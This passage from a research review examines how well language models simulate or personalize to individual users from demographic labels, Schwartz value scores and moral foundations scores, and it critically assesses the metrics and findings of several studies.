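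Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM, and three of the four models they tested moved significantly further from the group's typical answers. Using real conversations avoids the problem of invented users, but the check measured only distance from the group, and a model can move away from a group without moving toward the person. The amount of conversation needed also varied by model. In the invented career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% after three turns to 24% after five, while Qwen2.5-72B's hardly changed.

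### The explained-variation index

*When Synthetic Users Fail* measures stereotyping by asking how much of the variation in answers a label accounts for. Its index, which it calls the stereotyping index, is

explained-variation index = R²(model) − R²(people)

A positive value means that the label predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's. The researchers applied the measure to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, using 16 questions from the World Values Survey and three from the US General Social Survey.

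The index was positive for nearly every combination of question and group. The gap was even larger for trust in banks than for gender roles (10% against 60 to 69%, as noted earlier). Political views explained only about 1.5% of the real variation in trust in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Choosing a larger model did not help. Sonnet had a higher median index than Haiku on both surveys, and the larger Llama model had a higher one than the smaller when each gave single answers.

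As with the homogenization rate, part of this could come from sensible guessing. Take two groups of equal size in which 55% and 45% of people answer yes to a question. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the total variance is 0.25. The group averages are each 0.05 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership explains

0.0025 / 0.25 = 1%

of the variation. Now suppose a model must give one answer per person. Its best policy is to answer yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, which makes it right 55% of the time. Nobody who knows only the labels can do better. But membership now explains 100% of the variation in the model's answers, and the index is 0.99. The best possible guesser looks like an extreme bigot.

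One way around the problem is to ask the model for probabilities instead of a single answer. If 55% of one group and 45% of another would say yes, the model can then give exactly those figures. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tried both kinds of prompt, and the index stayed positive even with probabilities. On the World Values Survey, the median index for Sonnet was 0.107 with single answers and 0.103 with probabilities. For the larger Llama model, it fell from 0.136 to 0.054.

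The paper does not explain how it computes R² from probabilities, and the method determines whether this removes the artifact. If the calculation uses the full spread of probabilities, the perfect model in the example gets an R² of 1%, as it should. If it uses only each person's most likely answer or average predicted answer, the model gets 100% again, because everyone in a group then has the same value. The paper also doesn't state which prompt produced the figure of 60 to 69%. Some of the gap probably reflects real exaggeration, but the index can't show how much.

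The same paper's tests of individual accuracy are more informative because they compare the models with strong baselines. One is a simple lookup table, built from half of the survey respondents, that gives each new person the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The others are standard statistical models fitted to the same data.

On ten questions from the US survey, the best language model tied with the lookup table at 58.9% correct, while a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was correct 38.8% of the time and the language models between 17.0% and 27.7%. No language model beat the strongest baseline on either survey. The table has an advantage because it is built from real answers, and the gap on the World Values Survey narrows when near misses get partial credit. The three better models were off by about 1.85 points on average, and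 the table by 1.74.

A lookup table predicts the same answer for everyone with the same profile, so it would probably get a high explained-variation index too. If the models had simply given each group's typical answer, they should have been about as accurate as the table. Their larger errors suggest they often got the typical answer wrong.

### Who loses when a model gets a label

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* avoids most of the guessing problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each of five ratings with the distribution of ratings from real people in the group. The texts come from a collection that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled, and the ratings cover offensiveness, politeness and intimacy.

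A label that worked properly would shift a model's ratings by about as much as the group's real ratings differ from the overall average. The table compares this shift with the real difference for some of the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them to follow requests as a chatbot does.

| Group and task | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the label |
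|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men, offensiveness | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The label "Black" moved the ratings in the right direction, but by about 50% too much. Instruction-tuned models tend to put most of their probability on one or two ratings, so the guessing problem may still slightly affect that figure. That problem can't explain the results for women. Men rated the comments as very slightly more offensive than women did, so a model that only exaggerated real differences would have moved the two groups' ratings the other way. The models seem to have applied a common belief that women are more easily offended. For Asian raters, the label moved politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

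The effect of demographic labels varied by group. Averaged over all three tasks, labels moved instruction-tuned models further from the real ratings of women, Asian people and Black people. The drop in similarity was largest for offensiveness, where telling a model to rate as a Black person moved it away from Black raters by 0.074 on the score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced. This is equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from where it belongs on the five-point scale. For Black women, the drop was 0.087. On politeness, labels did not reduce similarity for any minority group.

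The improvements on politeness were partly accidental. Without labels, the models rated the emails much less polite than people did, and adding a label tended to raise the ratings whichever group it named. This brought the models' ratings closer to people's in general, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but made no better use of the labels. The researchers also tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the instruction-tuning that makes them chatbots. Labels improved these models' match with every group. Instruction-tuning is therefore a plausible source of the uneven effect, though the comparison doesn't identify what in that training causes it. The groups' real ratings are also somewhat uncertain, since each text had only about six raters in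 total.

Racial labels can also affect the emotions that models simulate. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, told four small recent models to react to news headlines as people of different races, genders and ages. In 82 of the 84 comparisons with a significant difference, the models gave Black characters more negative emotions than White ones. The difference remained for headlines that had nothing to do with race. The study measured emotions rather than values. It also had no human reactions for comparison, so it is evidence that racial labels change the models' responses, but not that either portrayal is inaccurate.

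### People whose views are unusual for their group

Stereotyping would matter less if a model dropped the stereotype once it was told what the person thinks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested whether models do this by giving them a group and an opinion together, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Liu and colleagues call such a combination incongruous because belonging to the group makes the opinion less likely. The models had to write statements that this person would agree with, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the opinion or its opposite.

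Across seven models, steering was 9.7% less successful for incongruous combinations than for congruous ones. The gap was widest for political opinions, which the models expressed 92.5% of the time when the stated opinion was typical of the group and 75.9% when it wasn't. For gender-related opinions, the figures were 82.8% and 78.1%. In some of the failures, the models expressed the group's stereotypical view even though the prompt had stated the opposite.

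The models were GPT-3.5 and members of the Llama 2 and Tulu 2 families, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5, the most capable of them, had no such gap on gender but a large one on politics, where it fell from 100% to 83.5%. The finding about people is less dated. In the survey data that Liu and colleagues used, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. It is quite ordinary to hold some view that is unusual for one's group, as Maria does.

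In a small experiment with a newer model, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the usual demographic profile along with statements based on the respondent's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that the statements gave the model further clues to the respondent's demographics, since they would be true of many people in the same group. But a rate closer to 100% doesn't show that the model's answers suited the respondents any worse, so the result is more a reason for further tests than a finding about stereotyping.

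### Attempts at a remedy

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried several ways to reduce the errors they had found. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" in the prompt with a typical name usually brought the responses closer to what members of the group had written, though not all the way. Using names worked less well for White men and women. The improvement fits the researchers' explanation of misportrayal, because a name is more likely than a group label to appear beside text that its bearer wrote. But a name is a poor way for a chatbot user to convey values, and it can't convey a disability.

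They also raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its responses became as varied in meaning as people's. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of responses, short descriptions of invented people that did not mention race, gender or age worked at least as well as demographic labels.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to stereotype. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*. Their instruction began "Do not assume that one demographic attribute determines another" and told the model to remain uncertain where information was missing. They compared it with giving the model richer descriptions of each person, using data from 100 people who had taken part in all 15 rounds of Understanding Society, a British household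 survey that began in 2009.

Their own method, LifeMem, gives a model each person's life history, such as job changes, illnesses and money troubles. It stores the events as text and looks up the five most relevant to each question. It trains a separate LoRA adapter for each person and updates it after every survey round, mixing in a few older events so that the adapter keeps what it learned from them.

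The researchers measured flattening by calculating how likely two members of the same group are to give different answers. The table shows how far the simulated groups were from the real ones on this measure, so lower numbers are better.

| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Profile and anti-stereotype instruction | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
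| Life story invented from the profile | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Profile and five events from other people's lives | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Profile and five events from the person's own life | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| LifeMem | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The instruction made flattening worse in two of the three models and hardly changed it in the third. In all three, it also moved the distribution of answers further from the real one. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the instruction rules out assumptions without adding information about the person, so a model that has to give one answer can still base it only on the labels.

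LifeMem did best with every model, but the middle rows make it hard to say why. Adding events from strangers' lives produced 35% to 46% of LifeMem's improvement over the plain profile. Stories that the model made up from the profile also helped, although they contained no new facts and carried the same risk of false inferences as a model-inferred written value profile. Adding almost any detail, true or false, makes simulated people differ from one another.

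The person's own events helped more than a stranger's, which suggests that true information has some value. But all of the study's measures, including the one for how answers change from one round to the next, compare the simulated population with the real one. Adding another woman's divorce to a simulated Maria's life history could improve the score without giving the model any true information about Maria. Researchers would have to compare each simulated answer with the real person's answer to find out whether a life history helps a model simulate the person who lived it.

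## Scores on Schwartz's value questionnaire

A model given only Maria's labels has to infer what she cares about. A value questionnaire replaces that inference with her own answers, which researchers convert into a score for each value on a fixed list. The best-known list comes from Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes his model of values as the most widely used in psychological research.

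### The circle of values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Security is a value in this sense because it can affect what someone thinks about care homes, taxes and motorcycles. An opinion about care homes alone is too specific to be one. People differ mainly in how they rank values. Hardly anyone is against safety or freedom, but people differ in how much of one they would give up for the other.

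Schwartz traces values to three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and groups' need to survive. For example, people can't live together for long unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others, so every society should recognize conformity as a value, even if some of its members give it little weight.

The theory also describes how values relate to one another. Someone who works hard for her own success will probably gain status too, but may have less time for people who need her help. Schwartz therefore arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart. He divides the circle into four groups. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence.

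| Group | Original 10 values | Refined 19 values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, dominance over people, control of resources, face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security, societal security, conformity to rules, avoiding upsetting others, tradition, humility |
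| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Caring, dependability, tolerance, concern for all people, protection of nature |

Hedonism, face and humility lie on the borders between groups, so their places in the table are partly a matter of convenience. The number of values is too. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuum of colours, which people can divide into as many named colours as they find useful. The original theory had ten values, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 and tested the new version on 6,059 people in ten countries.

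The finer division can change what a score predicts. The ten-value version combines concern for the stability of society and concern for one's own safety under security. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared about the stability of society tended to think immigration had bad consequences, while caring about one's own safety did not predict that view.

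If Schwartz's circular arrangement of values is right, a user's value profile should help a model predict answers to questions the user hasn't been asked. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains that a trait or attitude usually has its strongest positive link with one value, and that the links weaken steadily in both directions around the circle. Religiosity, for example, usually goes with high scores on tradition and low scores on hedonism. But this pattern holds across many people, and an individual can depart from it, as when someone who goes to Mass every Sunday ranks tradition below most of their other values.

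### From 57 answers to 19 scores

The current version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Each item describes a person in one sentence, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how similar the person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The idea is that people can recognize their values in someone else even if they have never put them into words. Most people finish in four to eight minutes.

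The raw score for a value is the average of its three ratings. Researchers then usually center the scores:

centered score = raw score − the person's average over all values

Suppose Maria's raw score for self-direction in action is 5.0 and her average over all 19 values is 4.1. Her centered score is the difference, +0.9. A neighbor who also scores 5.0, but who rates nearly everything highly and averages 5.4, gets −0.4. Self-direction is therefore a priority for Maria but not for her neighbor. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centering scores from a shorter version of the questionnaire whenever researchers compare people's priorities or relate them to other variables. Schwartz justifies centering by arguing that values affect attitudes and behavior through trade-offs, so their relative importance is usually what matters.

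Centering removes the difference between someone who feels strongly about everything and someone who feels strongly about very little. It also makes each person's scores add up to zero, so everyone whose scores differ at all has some negative ones. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that the person dislikes the value. If Maria's centered score for tradition is −0.7, her raw score is still a little above 3, which corresponds to "a little like me".

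Small differences between scores mean little. Each value has only three items, so changing one answer by one step moves the raw score by a third of a point. Schwartz reports that the internal consistency of the 19 scores averages 0.72 and goes as low as 0.48, where 1 would mean that the items for a value agreed perfectly.

Schwartz also acknowledges that people's priorities in a particular situation can differ from their general ones. Researchers can change the instructions to ask about one setting, such as work or family life. A chatbot would probably learn more about Maria's views on care homes from a family version, but less about her views on most other things.

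### Early ways of using a profile

Writing the scores into a prompt is the simplest way to use them, but this worked poorly in 2023. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, tried training instead. They grouped 54,763 respondents from 28 European countries into 100 clusters of people with similar value scores, then calculated the average profile of each cluster and each country. For each of these 128 profiles, they used LoRA to train a separate version of LLaMA-7B, a small early model.

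In one part of the training, the model learned which arguments a person with the profile would make. Kang and colleagues assumed that people make an argument only if they care enough about every value it expresses, so they used the lowest relevant score. For example, an argument for school prayer might express tradition and conformity. If the profile had 5 for tradition and 2 for conformity, they would use the 2, and the model would probably learn to say that it would not make the argument. In the other part, the model read arguments and learned to choose among the questionnaire's six answers according to the profile's score for the value involved.

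Kang and colleagues then had the models fill in Schwartz's questionnaire. They rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and calculated the mean squared error (lower is better). The trained models had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.146 for ChatGPT with the profile in its prompt. But models trained only on making arguments had an error of 0.182, hardly better than the 0.189 of untrained LLaMA with the profile and definitions of the values in its prompt. The low error of 0.034 therefore came mostly from training on the questionnaire's answer format.

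Predicting opinions on other survey questions is a more useful test. On this test, the trained models had an error of 0.099, and the prompt-based methods had errors between 0.137 and 0.221. Taking square roots gives a typical miss of about 31% of the answer scale for the trained models and 37% for the best of the others. The improvement is modest, but the study shows that value scores carry some information about the opinions of people with similar values. Because the profiles were averages, it doesn't show how well the scores predict any one person's opinions.

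Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025) objected in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* that existing methods treated values as independent and equally important. Their method, COUPLE, has a model rewrite an existing response in three steps. For example, the existing response might answer the question of whether schools should abandon uniforms by defending them because they preserve tradition and discipline.

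1. The model infers which value scores would lead someone to write that response. Here it gives tradition 5 out of 5 and self-direction 1.
2. It replaces these with the scores it is aiming for, such as self-direction 5 and hedonism 4.
3. It works out what a person with the new scores would say. To do this, it considers which values support or oppose each other and which matter more. Self-direction and hedonism are compatible here, so the new response can use both, but freedom of expression has to be the main reason and comfort only a bonus.

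Guo and colleagues tested COUPLE on 396 questions of this kind, using a second model to estimate the values in each response. With DeepSeek-R1, the rank correlation between these estimates and the target profile was 0.30 with no profile, 0.71 with the values listed in a prompt and 0.80 with COUPLE. With GPT-4.1-mini, COUPLE reached 0.78, but a general technique that makes a model explore several lines of reasoning reached 0.75. Much of the gain for GPT-4.1-mini may come from having it reason for longer, whether or not it reasons about how values relate. COUPLE also needs a capable model, since with Qwen2.5-7B it did worse than a plain instruction to plan before answering.

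These profiles were also averages, for ten countries and five groups, but the point about interdependence is sound. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) found that steering a model toward one value, either with a prompt or inside the model, can also shift others. For example, a developer who asks only for more self-direction may also reduce the model's emphasis on security.

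### Selecting values for one question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh moved from group averages to individuals. They also decided that a model should not see the whole profile, because most of the 19 values have nothing to do with any particular question. Their method first has a language model rate the relevance of each value to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. It then calculates

s = u × r

where u is the user's centered score for a value and r is its relevance. The two values with the highest s become targets. Up to two relevant values with negative user scores become low priorities.

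The extract from Maria's profile at the start of this report used the ten broad values. Her numbers differ slightly on the 19-value version because each score covers a narrower value and her average covers 19 scores. The table applies the rule to her question about the care home, using invented relevance ratings.

| Value | Maria's score (u) | Relevance (r) | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in action | +0.9 | 1 | +0.9 | Target |
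| Caring (benevolence) | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 | Target |
| Personal security | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | Left out |
| Tradition | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 | Low priority |

The prompt then tells the model that this person "STRONGLY values" the two targets, defines them, and instructs it to put them ahead of tradition. This is a better start than guessing that Maria must be traditional because she is a Catholic retired nurse. The scores don't include her religion or job, so the model can't stereotype her by either.

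A model given this prompt can still misread Maria. Her +0.6 for caring is only moderately above her average, but the prompt describes caring and self-direction in the same emphatic terms. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) treats the ability to express a value at a specified strength as a separate part of steerability, but this prompt doesn't specify how strongly to express each value. The prompt also omits security, though she is asking because of her father's falls. Schwartz defines self-direction in action as the freedom to determine one's own actions, so a model could easily conclude that Maria should choose the care home to get her own life back, when she is thinking of her father's freedom to stay in his house.

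The formula can also choose the wrong targets for other users. An irrelevant value always has an s of 0, so it outranks every relevant value that the user rates below her average. Someone with negative scores on all the relevant values could end up with two irrelevant targets.

To test the method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected questionnaire answers from a representative sample of 959 Americans. They chose 152 profiles that were as different as possible, eight for each value that could rank first. Language models wrote and checked 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. In one, the user has been offered a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on the user's help. The researchers used most of the requests for training and development and kept 132 for the final test, which paired each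 of them with every profile.

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The researchers then compared the order of these ratings with the order of the user's scores, counting only the values relevant to the scenario. With no tied ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Suppose a response to Maria stresses caring most, then security, then tradition, and self-direction least. Her own order is self-direction, caring, security, tradition. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so Σd² is 12 and ρ is −0.2. If the response instead stresses caring, then self-direction, then security, then tradition, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

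The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o judged how well the reasoning in each response supported its recommendation.

| What the model received | Rank correlation with the user's profile | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile, in words | 0.292 | 3.64 |
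| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and LoRA adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic labels made almost no difference. The full profile helped, and selecting the relevant values helped more. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found the same order when they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the full profile reached 0.214 and selected values reached 0.354. On Qwen3-8B, selected values reached 0.541 without any training, so the large benefit from LoRA may be partly specific to Llama.

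In a further experiment, the researchers removed the list of low priorities and left only the two targets. The correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. (The 0.363 differs slightly from the figure in the table because this experiment used half as many responses.) Telling the model only what matters most to Maria may be no better than giving it all 19 values, and the advantage of selection seems to depend on also telling it what matters less to her.

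The opening messages of 10,000 real chatbot conversations give some indication of how often a chatbot would need information about a user's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a clear conflict between values. They consider this a conservative estimate, since conflicts can also emerge later in a conversation or in requests that aren't for advice.

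### The cost in logic and the values that fit worst

The strongest personalization also lowered the ratings for logic. Part of that drop may come from the judge model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 52 people rate 299 of the responses using the judge's instructions. On these responses, the judge model's average rating fell from 3.97 with no personalization to 3.41 with selected values and LoRA, while the human average fell only from 4.10 to 3.88. But people agreed very little about logic, so their ratings are a rough guide.

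The match with the profile was worst for people who put self-enhancement first. Among those whose top value was dominance over people, the correlation was −0.04 with no information about the user and 0.41 with selected values and LoRA. Among those who put the protection of nature first, it rose from 0.24 to 0.61. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values are the hardest to steer the model toward, and suggest that its cautious and considerate defaults interfere.

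With the strongest method, the model moved at least as far for people who value dominance (a gain of 0.45) as for people who value nature (0.37). The dominance group still ended up with a worse match because the model's defaults were further from their values to begin with. With the full profile in a prompt, though, the dominance group gained only 0.08 and the nature group 0.18. People with unpopular values may therefore find it harder to get a chatbot to match them if they can only fill in its custom instructions.

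### Judging answers in Schwartz's terms

The comparison between value scores and demographics is less fair than it looks in the table, because the target profile, the prompt and the judge's ratings all used Schwartz values. If the judge had rated how much each response sounded like advice for a 58-year-old Republican woman, the demographic prompt would presumably have scored higher. The same relevance ratings also determined both the targets and which values counted toward the correlation.

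The instructions also differed. The prompt with value scores required the model's output to "embody and be consistent with these values". The prompt with demographics required the model only to tailor its framing, examples and practical advice when relevant, and did not include an instruction to infer what a person with those demographics might value. A model that ignored the demographic labels when choosing its recommendation was therefore arguably following its instructions.

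A better comparison would predict each person's 19 scores from her age, gender, ethnicity and politics, using the other respondents' answers. The predicted scores could then go through the same selection rule and prompt as the real ones. Any remaining difference would come from information in the questionnaire that isn't in her demographic labels. Demographics would probably still do worse, because most of them are only weakly related to values, but they might do better than 0.133.

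Comparisons among the Schwartz-based methods are more reliable, because each method started from the same questionnaire answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also told the judge to ignore the names of values and rate only the recommendation and reasoning. That should stop a model from scoring well just by writing "benevolence", but a model might still score well by paraphrasing the definitions in its prompt. One response from the version with LoRA praised the user's "freedom to direct your own path", which is close to Schwartz's definition of self-direction in action.

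COUPLE has a more serious version of this problem. Its first step is a procedure for estimating the values in a response, and Guo and colleagues graded the results with the same procedure, run on a different model. COUPLE could therefore correct its responses using nearly the same measure that would grade them. Human raters, however, also thought it reflected the target values better than a plain value prompt in 64% of comparisons and worse in 10%.

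Poole and Jahanbakhsh also asked 51 people to rate how strongly responses expressed particular values, without telling them which responses the model had personalized. Personalization with selected values raised the ratings of the targeted values by 0.19 points on the six-point scale and left the ratings of other values unchanged. The effect is small enough that readers might not notice it in ordinary use. The human ratings didn't cover the LoRA version, which had the highest correlation.

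Neither study tested whether the advice was good for the person receiving it. A response could match Maria's priorities perfectly and still give her bad advice about care homes. The participants in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's check had filled in the value questionnaire themselves, but the researchers told them to disregard their own values and whether they agreed with the advice, because people who are asked whether a response reflects their values may be swayed by its style or by how helpful it seems. Neither study checked whether a profile predicts what its owner would choose, which is the usual test of a specification.

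### From values to behavior

*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared people's values with how often they did things that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behavior. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

One of Maria's two targets comes from benevolence, the broad value that includes caring. Its weak link with behavior is not very surprising, because most people help a parent who keeps falling, whether or not they rank caring above other values. Values make less difference when people act under social pressure or out of necessity.

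*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* suggests that values affect behavior mostly indirectly, by shaping people's attitudes to particular things, which in turn shape what people do. In one experiment, participants read about situations with two possible courses of action that expressed different values. Their values predicted how attractive they found each option and which one they chose. But once the researchers took attractiveness into account, values did not improve the prediction of what participants chose. If a chatbot knew how Maria feels about care homes, her value scores might add little on that question.

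A value also can't influence someone until a situation brings it to mind. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of the research, lists this as one of the main steps between values and behavior. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's relevance rating is meant to anticipate that step, but the rating is the same for everyone. They acknowledge that the same scenario may bring different values to mind for different people. For example, one daughter might see the care-home question as a matter of duty and another as a matter of money.

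Defenders of value scores reply that the average correlation understates the link between values and behavior. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (2021) found that a value was more closely related to everyday behavior among people who considered it highly important than among those who didn't. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues found the same pattern in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, which measured Australian adults' behavior one and two years later. Highly important values therefore seem to be fairly lasting guides to what a person does. However, the 2021 study relied on people's own reports of their behavior, and someone who likes to think of herself as adventurous may exaggerate both how much she values adventure and how often she seeks it.

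A weak link between questionnaire scores and behavior would also matter less for advice than for prediction, since people can't always act on their values. Maria might put her father in a care home because she can't afford help in his house, and still want a chatbot to start by looking for ways to keep him at home.

The defenders' findings support only half of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method. They are a good reason to steer toward the values a user ranks highest, since those are most closely related to her behavior. But the method's advantage over the full profile seems to come from the list of low priorities, and low-ranked values predict behavior least well. Maria, for example, scored −0.7 on tradition but still wanted to keep her mother's ring in the family.

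## Moral foundations scores and the choice of inventory

Maria's choice about the ring may have had more to do with loyalty than with tradition. She may feel that the family owes it to her mother to keep it. Schwartz's list has no separate score for loyalty to one's group, but there is one on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, another inventory researchers use to describe people's values to language models.

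### The foundations and their questionnaires

In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) compare two explanations of why different societies have similar moral rules. One is that societies face similar problems, such as settling disputes, and often find similar solutions. The other, nativism, is that evolution built knowledge about harm, fairness and respect for authority into the human mind. Haidt and Joseph defend a modified nativism, in which people share innate intuitions from which each culture develops its own virtues. On his website, Haidt compares moral judgments to judgments of beauty, which people make quickly and explain afterwards.

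This account grew into moral foundations theory. Its original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Haidt argues in *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology* that morality is about more than harm and fairness, and that psychologists should pay more attention to its collective and religious parts.

The standard questionnaire, which Jesse Graham and colleagues published in 2011, has 30 items. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) describes its two halves. In the first, people rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to deciding whether something is right or wrong. In the second, they rate their agreement with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." All ratings run from 0 to 5, and a foundation's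 score is the average of its six items.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), revised the questionnaire using data from 25 populations. They found that fairness combined two distinct foundations. Equality means giving everyone the same treatment and opportunities, and proportionality means giving people what their actions deserve. Suppose Maria often visits her father and her brother rarely does. Equality favors leaving them equal shares of their father's house, while proportionality favors leaving more to Maria. A single fairness score can't show which division she would consider right.

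Other researchers keep fairness as one foundation and add liberty, so "the six moral foundations" can mean two different lists. The difference matters for Maria because her strongest conviction is that her father should run his own life, and the revised questionnaire has no liberty score to record it.

Schwartz's questionnaire measures which goals matter to a person, while foundation scores measure what she considers when judging right and wrong. The foundations leave out achievement, pleasure and excitement, which matter in choosing a career but are not moral standards for most people. Schwartz's list has no separate score for purity or proportionality. Foundation scores should therefore be more useful if Maria asks whether her brother owes her anything, and Schwartz's if she asks whether to go back to work. The two inventories also overlap. When *VALUEFLOW* trained a model to place texts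 about similar values close together, authority ended up near Schwartz's conformity and security.

### Comparing scores across cultures

If the foundations are innate, the questionnaire should measure the same things everywhere. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports a test of a short version in 30 societies, both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD. The results supported at least five separate foundations, but the items' loadings differed between the two kinds of society. A loading is the λ in

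answer = a + λ × foundation + error

where "foundation" is how much the person really cares about, say, purity, and a is the item's starting level. Suppose λ for a purity item is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another. Two people whose concern for purity differs by one point will then give answers 0.8 points apart in the first country and only 0.4 apart in the second. To compare average scores between countries, researchers need a to be the same as well.

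The same five headings may therefore be useful worldwide even though a score of 4 means different things in Texas and Turkey. Atari goes further in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), which quotes him as saying that "the nature of morality might vary from one culture to another". His research covered 25 populations, but included only people with enough education to complete an online survey. These limits don't prevent a chatbot from comparing Maria with other Americans, but they are a problem for a developer who trains a model on scores from one country and uses it in another.

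### Predicting what a person would do

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) tested whether models can predict a person's moral choices from foundation scores. Its dataset, UniMoral, covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Participants read short dilemmas and chose between two actions. In one dilemma, a teacher must decide whether to report a student who cares for a disabled relative and has plagiarized much of a thesis. Llama models wrote 288 dilemmas based on classic ones from psychology and adapted another 200 from Reddit posts. Three people answered each dilemma in each language, giving 1,464 choices per language.

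Participants then completed the revised moral foundations questionnaire and Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which measures cultural dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They also gave demographic details and wrote a short description of themselves.

Three small models each used one of four descriptions of a person to predict that person's choice. The published prompt for the moral profile defines the six foundations and instructs the model to think like a person who values them in a given order. This ranking leaves out the distances between scores. Someone whose scores run from 3.9 to 4.1 can have the same ranking as someone whose scores run from 1 to 5, though only the second person has strong priorities.

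The table gives F1 scores averaged over the six languages. Because the two options are about equally common, F1 is close to the percentage of correct predictions, and random guessing scores about 50.

| Description of the person | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of moral foundations | 57.9 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 57.0 |
| Self-description | 56.8 | 63.6 | 50.1 | 56.8 |
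| Past choices | 57.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 | 55.3 |
| Hofstede's cultural dimensions | 57.7 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 |

Kumar and Jurgens report that even the foundation profiles, the best of the four descriptions, did not do significantly better than chance. Changing the description shifted results by less than two points on average, while changing the model shifted them by about nine.

They nevertheless conclude that moral values and self-descriptions greatly improve performance. The experiment can't support that, because they never ran the models without a description. A model given no description could still score above 50 by picking the action that most people prefer, so perhaps none of the descriptions helped.

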